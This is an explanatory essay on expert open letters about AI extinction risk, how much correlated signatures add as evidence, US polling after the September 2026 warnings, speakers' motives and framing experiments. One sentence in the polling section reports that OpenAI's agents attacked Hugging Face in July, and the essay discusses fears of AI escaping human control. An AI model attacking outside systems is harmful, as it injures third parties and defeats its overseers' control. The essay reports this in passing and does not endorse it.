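All of them could sign because the statement calls only for tools that the world "may need" to use. One signatory wrote that the statement needed much more clarity about what pacing meant. Nolan also found the language careful and slightly vague, and quoted two outside observers. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, saw "strong consensus" across rival companies, while Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Both can be right, because the consensus is about having the option to slow down.

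Chan and colleagues took the opposite approach, with few names and many specific claims. They argue that AI could do most AI research within a few years. If their estimates from past progress held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

The paper also explains what could prevent this. New ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a model can take months. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and the size of any acceleration as uncertain. Co-authoring such a paper is a bigger commitment than signing a one-sentence statement, although its 22 co-authors may not all be equally sure of every claim.

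Some of this caution got lost when the paper reached the news. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, initially reported the authors as saying that self-improving AI "will" create an intelligence explosion, while the paper says it could. Further down, the article reports that they consider this far from certain and lists the obstacles. A reader who stopped early would have believed there was a stronger consensus than the authors had expressed.

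### When a statement claims that experts agree

The Future of Life Institute's November 2026 release opens by saying "Experts agree" that rushing towards self-improving AI will rapidly create systems people cannot control and could cost millions of lives. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says further down that "most experts" expect people to lose control if AI is allowed to improve itself autonomously. The release cites no survey for either claim.

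There is good evidence that many experts are worried about AI, but not that they agree on what will happen. Most of the researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews were worried about automated AI research, but they disagreed about how close it was. Even Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wrote only that people *could* lose control of AI.

The release promotes *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026, in German) reports that the statement had about 430 signatures by the evening after its publication. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and "is not a safe AI company", but it does not claim that experts agree.

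People with opposite views on AI risk could sign this. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include "Beff Jezos", the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also signed, as did Marcus, who doubts forecasts of imminent extinction, and Dietterich, the critic of AI Impacts' survey. Many of the best-known names belong to experts in other fields, such as law, economics and physics. Their agreement is some evidence about Anthropic's reputation but very little evidence about how likely AI is to escape control.

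The superintelligence statement makes expert agreement a condition for lifting the ban, but it does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Which scientists count could decide whether the ban is lifted, since the median estimate of existential risk among safety leaders was several times that of conference authors.

### How much a thousand signatures add

Even if an open letter stated exactly what each signatory believed, a thousand signatures would not be a thousand independent pieces of evidence. When several experts estimate the same quantity, averaging their estimates tends to cancel out their errors if those errors are independent. But if the experts all relied on the same misleading report, they share an error that averaging cannot remove.

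A standard formula gives the size of this effect. Let *n* be the number of experts and *r* the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (*v* ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *m* independent experts, it would be *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

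If each pair of opinions has correlation *r*, *n* opinions carry as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 20 people at *r* = 0.5, that is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation *r* | 20 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between signatories' opinions is *r* = 0.5, going from 20 signatories to 1,000 adds almost no evidence. Even at *r* = 0.1, 1,000 signatories count as fewer than ten independent opinions.

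The formula assumes that all the experts are equally reliable, that every pair's errors are equally correlated and that nobody selected the experts for their answers. It also treats each opinion as a numerical estimate, whereas a signature only records agreement. Nobody has measured *r*, the correlation between AI researchers' errors, so 0.5 is an illustration. Agreement between experts doesn't by itself show that their errors are correlated, since they may agree because each has found the truth.

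*r* is probably well above zero for *Pacing the Frontier*. About 76% of the signatories in the July copy came from two companies, whose staff see the same internal results and talk to one another. Several comments also rely on the same argument, that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. The signatories may be right, but if one of them is wrong, the others probably are too.

Some of the same people also signed or co-wrote more than one of these documents, so counting them as three separate expert verdicts counts some experts twice. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper in September. Hinton and Bengio, two of their co-authors, had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

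Adding names to a letter strengthens the evidence most when the new signatories rely on different sources. At *r* = 0.5, a list of 1,000 colleagues is worth about 2 independent opinions, and adding 20 more colleagues barely changes that. Adding 20 people from another field, whose errors are unrelated to those of the original signatories, would raise the total to about 3.9 if the two groups were weighted properly. This assumes that the newcomers are just as reliable, which is doubtful if their field has little to do with AI.

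The third assumption clearly fails for open letters, because people sign them when they already agree. Most people already expected many of the industry's thousands of researchers to be worried, so a list of worried researchers should change their estimate of the danger less than the formula implies.

### What insiders learn about one another

Letters can still be useful to the people who sign them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Center for AI Safety gave the same purpose for its 2023 statement.

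Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would support a slowdown, but each thinks that only ten colleagues agree. If nobody wants to speak up without at least 30 allies, all 60 stay silent, and their silence makes the low estimate look correct. A list with 40 names would show the others that they have enough allies, without changing anyone's opinion about AI.

Correlated errors matter much less when a letter is used to gauge support for a rule. A thousand colleagues whose fears come from the same essay may count as only two independent opinions about the danger, but they are still a thousand people who might support the rule. A Google engineer who signed made this argument, writing that coordination becomes possible once people at AI labs, in China as well as the United States, see that people at other labs also want to slow down.

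Some evidence suggests that researchers need this information. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, more than half of respondents guessed that their forecasts of human-level AI differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, although the forecasts varied widely. Some staff also seem to hesitate to speak openly, since 267 of the 1,134 people listed in the July copy of *Pacing the Frontier* signed anonymously. Colleagues can see from an anonymous signature that they have an ally, but they can't tell whom to talk to.

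This benefit also depends on the letter's wording. Colleagues can learn from *Pacing the Frontier* that many others want the option to slow down, but not how many would use it. A letter could also mislead staff if they took a thousand signatures to mean that most of the industry agreed. An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies would serve Schulman's purpose better, because it would count the people who disagree.

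### How the public received the 2023 statement

Americans have mostly agreed with the extinction statement in polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement's wording, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Among attendees of the Harvard talk on AI risk in March 2026, 93% agreed before it and 96% afterwards. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 59% agreement and 26% disagreement in its survey of the American public.

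To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 Americans to explain their answers in their own words, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories. Some comments fitted more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
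| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to the priority given to AI. Someone who thinks nuclear war or climate change is more urgent can disagree with the statement and still support rules to make AI safer. Experts who did not sign may have had the same objection, which is another reason not to assume they are unworried.

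Like Etzioni in 2016, those who said "not yet" often concluded that a danger needs no attention now because they believed it was not close. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems matter more (43% versus 28%). This may help explain the low agreement among Harvard undergraduates, though nobody asked them for their reasons.

More people may have doubted that AI could cause extinction than the 23.4% of the 342, or about 7% of all 1,101 respondents, who gave that as a reason. People wrote down whichever reason came to mind, and some who agreed with the statement may also have had doubts. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that asked for probabilities, 13% of people put the chance of extinction at exactly zero, and the median estimate was 15%.

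These polls also don't show whether the famous signatories persuaded anyone. They measured whether respondents agreed with a statement, not how many experts respondents thought agreed with it. To test the effect of the signatures, researchers would have to show the same statement to two randomly assigned groups and the list of names to only one.

### Commercial motives and present harms

Critics of these statements often suspect the companies benefit from them. In the Future of Life Institute's release, its chair Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while telling investors it is a competitive advantage. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes a narrower complaint in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He thinks companies exaggerate how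 far they need to coordinate, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

*Pacing the Frontier* states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the Reuters report, current and former laboratory researchers insisted that their fears were sincere, not marketing. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was "firmly opposed" to regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

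The researchers may well be sincere, and the anonymous signatories gain no public credit for signing. But sincerity would not answer Irving's argument, because people can sincerely fear a race and still underestimate what their own company can do about it. The statement also put little burden on the companies, since it did not commit them to slow down.

Other critics object to what the statements leave out. In May 2023, the Washington Post reported that many researchers and engineers thought talk of killer AI distracted from harms the technology was already causing, such as copyright chaos and threats to privacy, as quoted in Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?* The Center for AI Safety's page acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", but the sentence people signed mentioned only extinction. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* raised present harms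 in their comments. One at Meta listed discrimination and privacy violations alongside loss of control, and one at Anthropic mentioned labour markets and the environment.

In 2016, Dafoe and Russell had answered the related complaint that gloomy predictions ignore AI's benefits by comparing it to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might bring cheap electricity. Similarly, someone can call extinction a priority without denying that present harms such as discrimination are priorities too. This argument does not settle whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from other harms, which depends on how audiences react. A longer statement could have covered both extinction and present harms, but each added claim would have given someone a reason not to sign.

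## How a speaker's reputation, employer and motives affect belief

The names on an open letter about AI can persuade readers for several reasons. A signer may know the subject or have nothing to gain if readers agree. People can be even more persuasive when they speak against their own interest. When the head of a tobacco company admits that cigarettes kill, listeners can rule out the most obvious motive for lying.

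Few speakers on AI risk are both independent and up to date. Company researchers know the most about unreleased systems but have money at stake. A retired professor may be independent but out of date. People who give up money to leave an AI company and warn about it come closest to having both advantages, which helps explain how much attention one resignation got in September 2026.

### Experiments that change only the source

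A source effect is a difference in how persuasive the same message is depending on who delivers it. Researchers measure it by showing randomly chosen groups the same text attributed to different people. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans recruited online.

Four groups read a short text and a fifth read nothing. The positive text explained how AI could save energy in buildings, and the negative text explained that AI could use as much electricity as a country. Each text had one version that cited a scientific source and another that cited a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each group's average rating differed from that of the group that read nothing.

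| Text | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The average gap between the positive and negative texts was about 50 points, while changing the source made a difference of at most 2 points. The scientific version of the negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 7.6 points, the largest rise of any version. But when Brodeur and colleagues compared the two sources directly, they found a clear difference on only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI. With so many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result.

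This is good evidence that it matters little whether people hear about research from a scientist or a journalist, but much weaker evidence that speakers don't matter. The news version also reported research and gave the same figures, so readers may have attributed the findings to scientists either way. Neither source had an obvious financial stake in AI, so the experiment did not test how self-interest affects belief.

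An earlier experiment by Hafner and others, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, partly answers this objection. It used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, and the messenger again made no difference. However, the participants were choosing how to heat their homes, which people can judge partly from their own experience. People have much less experience to draw on when judging the risk of human extinction, so they may rely more on who is speaking.

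A direct test would give random groups the same warning about extinction but tell each group it came from a different speaker, such as a university scientist, a company head, a former employee or a politician. The Engagious message test of August 2026 could not do this, because its argument was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of catastrophe, and it could not be made without their names.

### How Americans rate AI scientists and company leaders

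The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists. The researchers asked about credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction and benefit. Worry about unintended consequences, which is a doubt about prudence, explained most of the negative view.

Someone who thinks AI scientists understand their systems very well but are careless about the consequences might believe a scientist's account of what AI can do and still doubt the same scientist's assurance that it is safe. Ratings of AI scientists did not rise significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became much more common in everyday life.

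People who expect side effects from a technology don't necessarily oppose it. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin survey report, 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it will have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. More people also thought it would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

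In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Some of this distrust seems to be about money. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans for their views in their own words, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included developers' profit motives.

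### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not make such decisions alone.

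Reports differed on how much he had seen. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put his time at "the lab" at three years, but he had divided those years between two companies. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told her that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors but worried about what it might do later. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

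Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct, and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger kept his job, so his reply is evidence that at least one senior person shared Coxon's fear but did not conclude, as Coxon had, that it was a reason to leave.

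On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. He also called for independent auditors and international rules. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed on social media that progress should be slower.

President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk and continued to treat AI as an economic and technological priority, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. That argument is separate from dismissing the risk, since a person could think that AI may well kill everyone and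 still believe that things would be worse if the US slowed down alone.

Some critics attacked Amodei personally. *Hey Dario* (2026), a 14 September editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called him "the most annoying CEO in the country" and labelled him an effective altruist. That label alone may give readers who distrust the movement a reason to ignore his forecast.

### Whether the warnings changed public opinion

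The day after Amodei's essay came out, the polling firm Public First began a three-day survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the 63% reported in the news. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. His headline overstates the poll's findings, since the largest of the three worried groups chose only "moderate".

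Earlier polls that also asked about the end of humanity include one in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a YouGov poll from October 2025, and the magazine The Argument's survey of registered voters, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The table compares them with the Politico and Quinnipiac polls.

| Date | What respondents thought or felt | Share |
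|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

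The last three rows are not enough to show that the September warnings more than doubled the number of frightened people, because the poll questions were worded differently. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully answer that extinction is not likely, that there is a moderate risk, and that they are very concerned. This person would count as worried in both September polls but not in the May–June poll.

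The two polls from before the warnings that asked what was "likely" found 53% and 27%, a gap of 26 points. Unless the share of people expecting the end of humanity halved in about eight months, much of that gap must come from the wording, the sample or the method. The September figure of 63% is a rise of 10 points if the starting point is 53%, or 36 points if it is 27%.

Wording also influenced what people seemed to want done. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. Some people who would choose a pause over continuing probably prefer a slowdown when offered one, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that support for a halt collapsed in two weeks. This fits the headline finding of CBS News' poll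 report *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison because Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. So the warnings don't seem to have made people much gloomier about AI in general, though someone could become afraid of extinction without changing their answer about daily life.

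YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). The rise among liberals is large, but AI improved greatly and much else happened over those three years, so it is hard to attribute the rise to any one cause.

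Concern about AI was rising before Coxon resigned. In August 2026, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that worry had grown over several years and was still rising among young adults, partly over jobs. But the share of Americans who felt cautious about advances in AI was nearly the same in a survey MarketingProfs reported in late 2024 (53%) and a YouGov (2026) survey in spring 2026 (54%).

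People were also hearing other news about AI risk. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and new details were still coming out when Politico published its poll. Quinnipiac said its results followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could refer to the attack as much as to anything Coxon or Amodei wrote. Even a perfect pair of polls from 7 and 17 September would therefore measure the combined effect of everything people heard in between.

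The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July. If it repeated them after September, researchers could at least narrow down when any change in opinion happened and see whether opinion moved faster than it had between spring and summer. To isolate the effect of the warnings, they would need an experiment that showed the warnings to some people and not to others, but by late September it would have been hard to find many Americans who hadn't already heard about them.

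### Republicans, Democrats and the president

In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. They differed more over a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured.

Other questions produced larger gaps between the parties. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Respondents could have been thinking of dangers other than existential risk, so the parties may disagree more about those.

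Republicans were already less concerned than Democrats before September, at least on a broader question, so the president may not be the reason they are calm. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

Republicans also don't seem to have adopted Trump's priorities. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, days after Amodei's essay.

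| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's work as president | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% | 9% |

Among Republicans, 73% put safety first, nearly as large a share as among Democrats, but only 28% thought Trump did. Yet just 18% disapproved of his AI policy, and the largest group was unsure. Many of them apparently had a view on AI but had not yet connected it to their view of the president. "Safety" can also mean protecting children or preventing fraud, so not all of the 73% are worried about extinction.

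Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by early October. That is higher than the 52% in the September poll, but 29% of its respondents were unsure, and the two samples differed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that most voters thought both the administration and Congress took AI's risks too lightly (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

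The longer trend suggests that existential risk is becoming partisan. In 2023, conservatives were 3 points more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, and by September 2026 they were 17 points less concerned. Conservatives may have followed Trump, or liberals may have come to associate AI with a president they oppose. In 2025, Dror Walter, who led the study of AI scientists' reputation, said AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

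### The claim that warnings of doom are marketing

In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders warn of human extinction to make their products seem more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed their warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in these leaders. If the two polls describe the same public, at least about 24% of people distrust the leaders but think their warnings are sincere. People can reasonably hold both views if they see the warnings as an admission that the leaders' own products could be dangerous.

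People who say AI companies' warnings are marketing think that a frightening AI looks powerful, that looking powerful helps a company more than the fear hurts it, and that its leaders issue warnings for this reason rather than because they are afraid. Some conclude that the danger is invented.

AI that seems frightening plausibly also seems powerful. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which assumes that talk of extinction can raise it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

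It is much less clear whether marketing based on fear benefits AI companies overall. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Marketing that leaves most of the public wanting to restrict the product is an obvious risk for the seller.

But a warning can harm the speaker's interests less than it seems to. If all the leading companies slow down together, none loses its place, and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei also had a reputation to repair, because his essay appeared four days after one of his company's researchers had accused it of gambling with people's lives. His call for a slowdown was therefore not clearly against his interest, although this doesn't show that he was insincere.

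A better example of speaking against interest is Amodei's essay from January 2026, long before the resignation. He named AI companies as a risk because they control powerful models and can influence many millions of users. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he found this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. Such candour could also help a company's image, but a theory that counts both boasting and self-criticism as advertising is very hard to test.

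The theory that warnings about AI risk are marketing is least convincing for employees. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of his shares, and Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its central problem. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. These people may still have gained something. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares and became famous overnight, and Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had probably already received their shares. But becoming famous for accusing AI companies does little to help sell AI.

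A personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because people also make speeches they don't mean for the publicity. To use invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company head truly fears catastrophe. Heads who fear it issue warnings 60% of the time, and heads who don't fear it do so 30% of the time. A warning should then raise your estimate that the fear is real from 50% to 60 ÷ (60 + 30) = 67%.

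Suppose that 10% of researchers who fear catastrophe would resign and give up shares, but only 0.5% of those who don't fear it would. If you again start out 50% sure that a researcher fears catastrophe, their doing so should raise your estimate to 10 ÷ (10 + 0.5), or about 95%. Resigning is strong evidence even though most researchers who fear catastrophe stay in their jobs, because hardly anyone else would do it.

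The 95% is the probability that the researcher is afraid, not that AI is dangerous. Coxon and Hubinger may be sincere and still be wrong. Likewise, the danger could be real even if a warning about it was proven to be marketing, just as fire is dangerous even though companies that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of it.

### Optimists with something to sell

People who are suspicious of company leaders who warn about AI should be equally suspicious of those who offer reassurance. Nvidia could lose a lot of chip sales if AI development slowed. Its head, Jensen Huang, may be right to reject extinction warnings, and he may be sincere, but he would have a reason to reassure people even if he were worried.

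Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, is privately calm about AI risk. If he would publicly dismiss the danger 90% of the time if calm and 60% of the time if worried, hearing him dismiss it should raise your estimate to only 90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 60%. It would be more informative if he said that his customers should buy fewer chips, because that would go against his company's interests.

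LeCun also has a stake, because strict rules could hold back the AI company he runs. But journalists were already quoting him as a sceptic in 2015, long before he founded AMI Labs, so the company can't be the original reason for his view. It is also useful to check whether pessimists held their opinions before they had a motive for them. As Isaac points out, Amodei had warned about AI's risks for years before his September essay, though he was running Anthropic for much of that time.

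Trump has political reasons to play down the dangers of AI, since he has promised growth and competition with China, and those dangers would call for restraint. He has no special knowledge of AI, but many of his supporters may trust him more than they trust any scientist or company head.

Some people with low estimates have no obvious commercial motive. The superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% were not selling chips or raising money for a laboratory, so a critic who discounts Huang's views because of his motives cannot dismiss their estimate for the same reason.

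## What optimistic and pessimistic messages do to public opinion

In the experiment on AI and energy, readers responded far more to what a text said about AI than to whether it cited a scientist or a journalist. Most messages about AI are broader than those texts and also have a framing, meaning that they emphasize some aspects of AI over others. Two writers who agree on every fact about AI can still leave opposite impressions if one writes about new medicines and the other about lost jobs.

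### The four main framings

People who present AI as a catastrophic risk think the possibility of extinction or permanent loss of control matters more than anything else about AI. They believe the stakes are so high that even a fairly small probability of catastrophe justifies drastic precautions.

Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. If AI can cure diseases and make people richer, then each year of delay means more deaths and less wealth, so they want development to go as fast as possible. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the milder view that people should be free to experiment unless somebody can show why they should stop.

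Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to spread through society over decades, as electricity's did. They think this gives people time to adapt, and that we can stay in control of AI without drastic new measures.

Others want the public to focus on harms AI already causes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives get extremely rich. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made a similar case and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

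These framings compete for attention, but one person can consistently hold the beliefs behind several of them.

### How two labels hide the range of views

In online arguments, people often call anyone who warns of catastrophe a "doomer" and anyone who opposes a slowdown an "accelerationist". The labels can cast doubt on people's motives. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, Dragu (2026) asks whether the warnings are an excuse for global control. A reader who shares that suspicion may dismiss Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% along with Yampolskiy's 99%, although the two have very different implications.

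The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" don't cover all the views people can hold about AI. There are eight possible sets of answers to just three yes-or-no questions: whether AI could cause extinction, whether it will soon surpass humans, and whether governments should slow it down. Someone who answers no, no and yes, perhaps because they fear for their job, fits neither label.

Formal debates also sort people into two sides. On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates staged one on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The table is based on von Wendt's summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt openly favoured Bengio and Tegmark.

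| | Bengio | Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI research an existential threat? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
| Will superhuman AI seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| What is wrong with worrying about extinction? | – | – | Too much caution stifles innovation | It takes attention from present risks |

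LeCun agreed with his opponents that superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future, while his partner, Mitchell, thought it was a long way off. His case depended on people building it safely, so evidence that companies are careless would weaken his case but have little effect on hers. A listener who remembers only that two experts said no would miss this difference.

Von Wendt's summary also shows how easily people misremember expert opinion. He first recorded Bengio as putting existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio replied in a comment that the range was for the probability of superhuman AI, and that he had got it from an informal show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

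Written coverage is more varied. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) identifies many topics in news and Twitter posts about AI, including bias, European law, hate speech and the replacement of workers. Writers can also combine these topics. For example, a critic might link the chips that run AI to fear of either uncontrolled AI or environmental damage.

### Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

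Lennard's and Mitchell's complaint about distraction includes the testable claim that hearing about extinction makes people care less about harms AI is causing now. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

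Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

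Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms ("capability"), how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
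| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
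| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi had planned 69 tests, and about three would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the *p*-values upwards.

The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though only one of those rises was clearly more than chance, so the headlines don't seem to have distracted people from present harms.

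The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which came very close to the threshold. Study 3 asked more people the same question and found no fall. Its published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distracting effect is unlikely. Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two studies. The reason might be that Study 3 had no British participants, or that it asked everyone to rate every statement, whereas Study 2 asked each person about only one of each kind.

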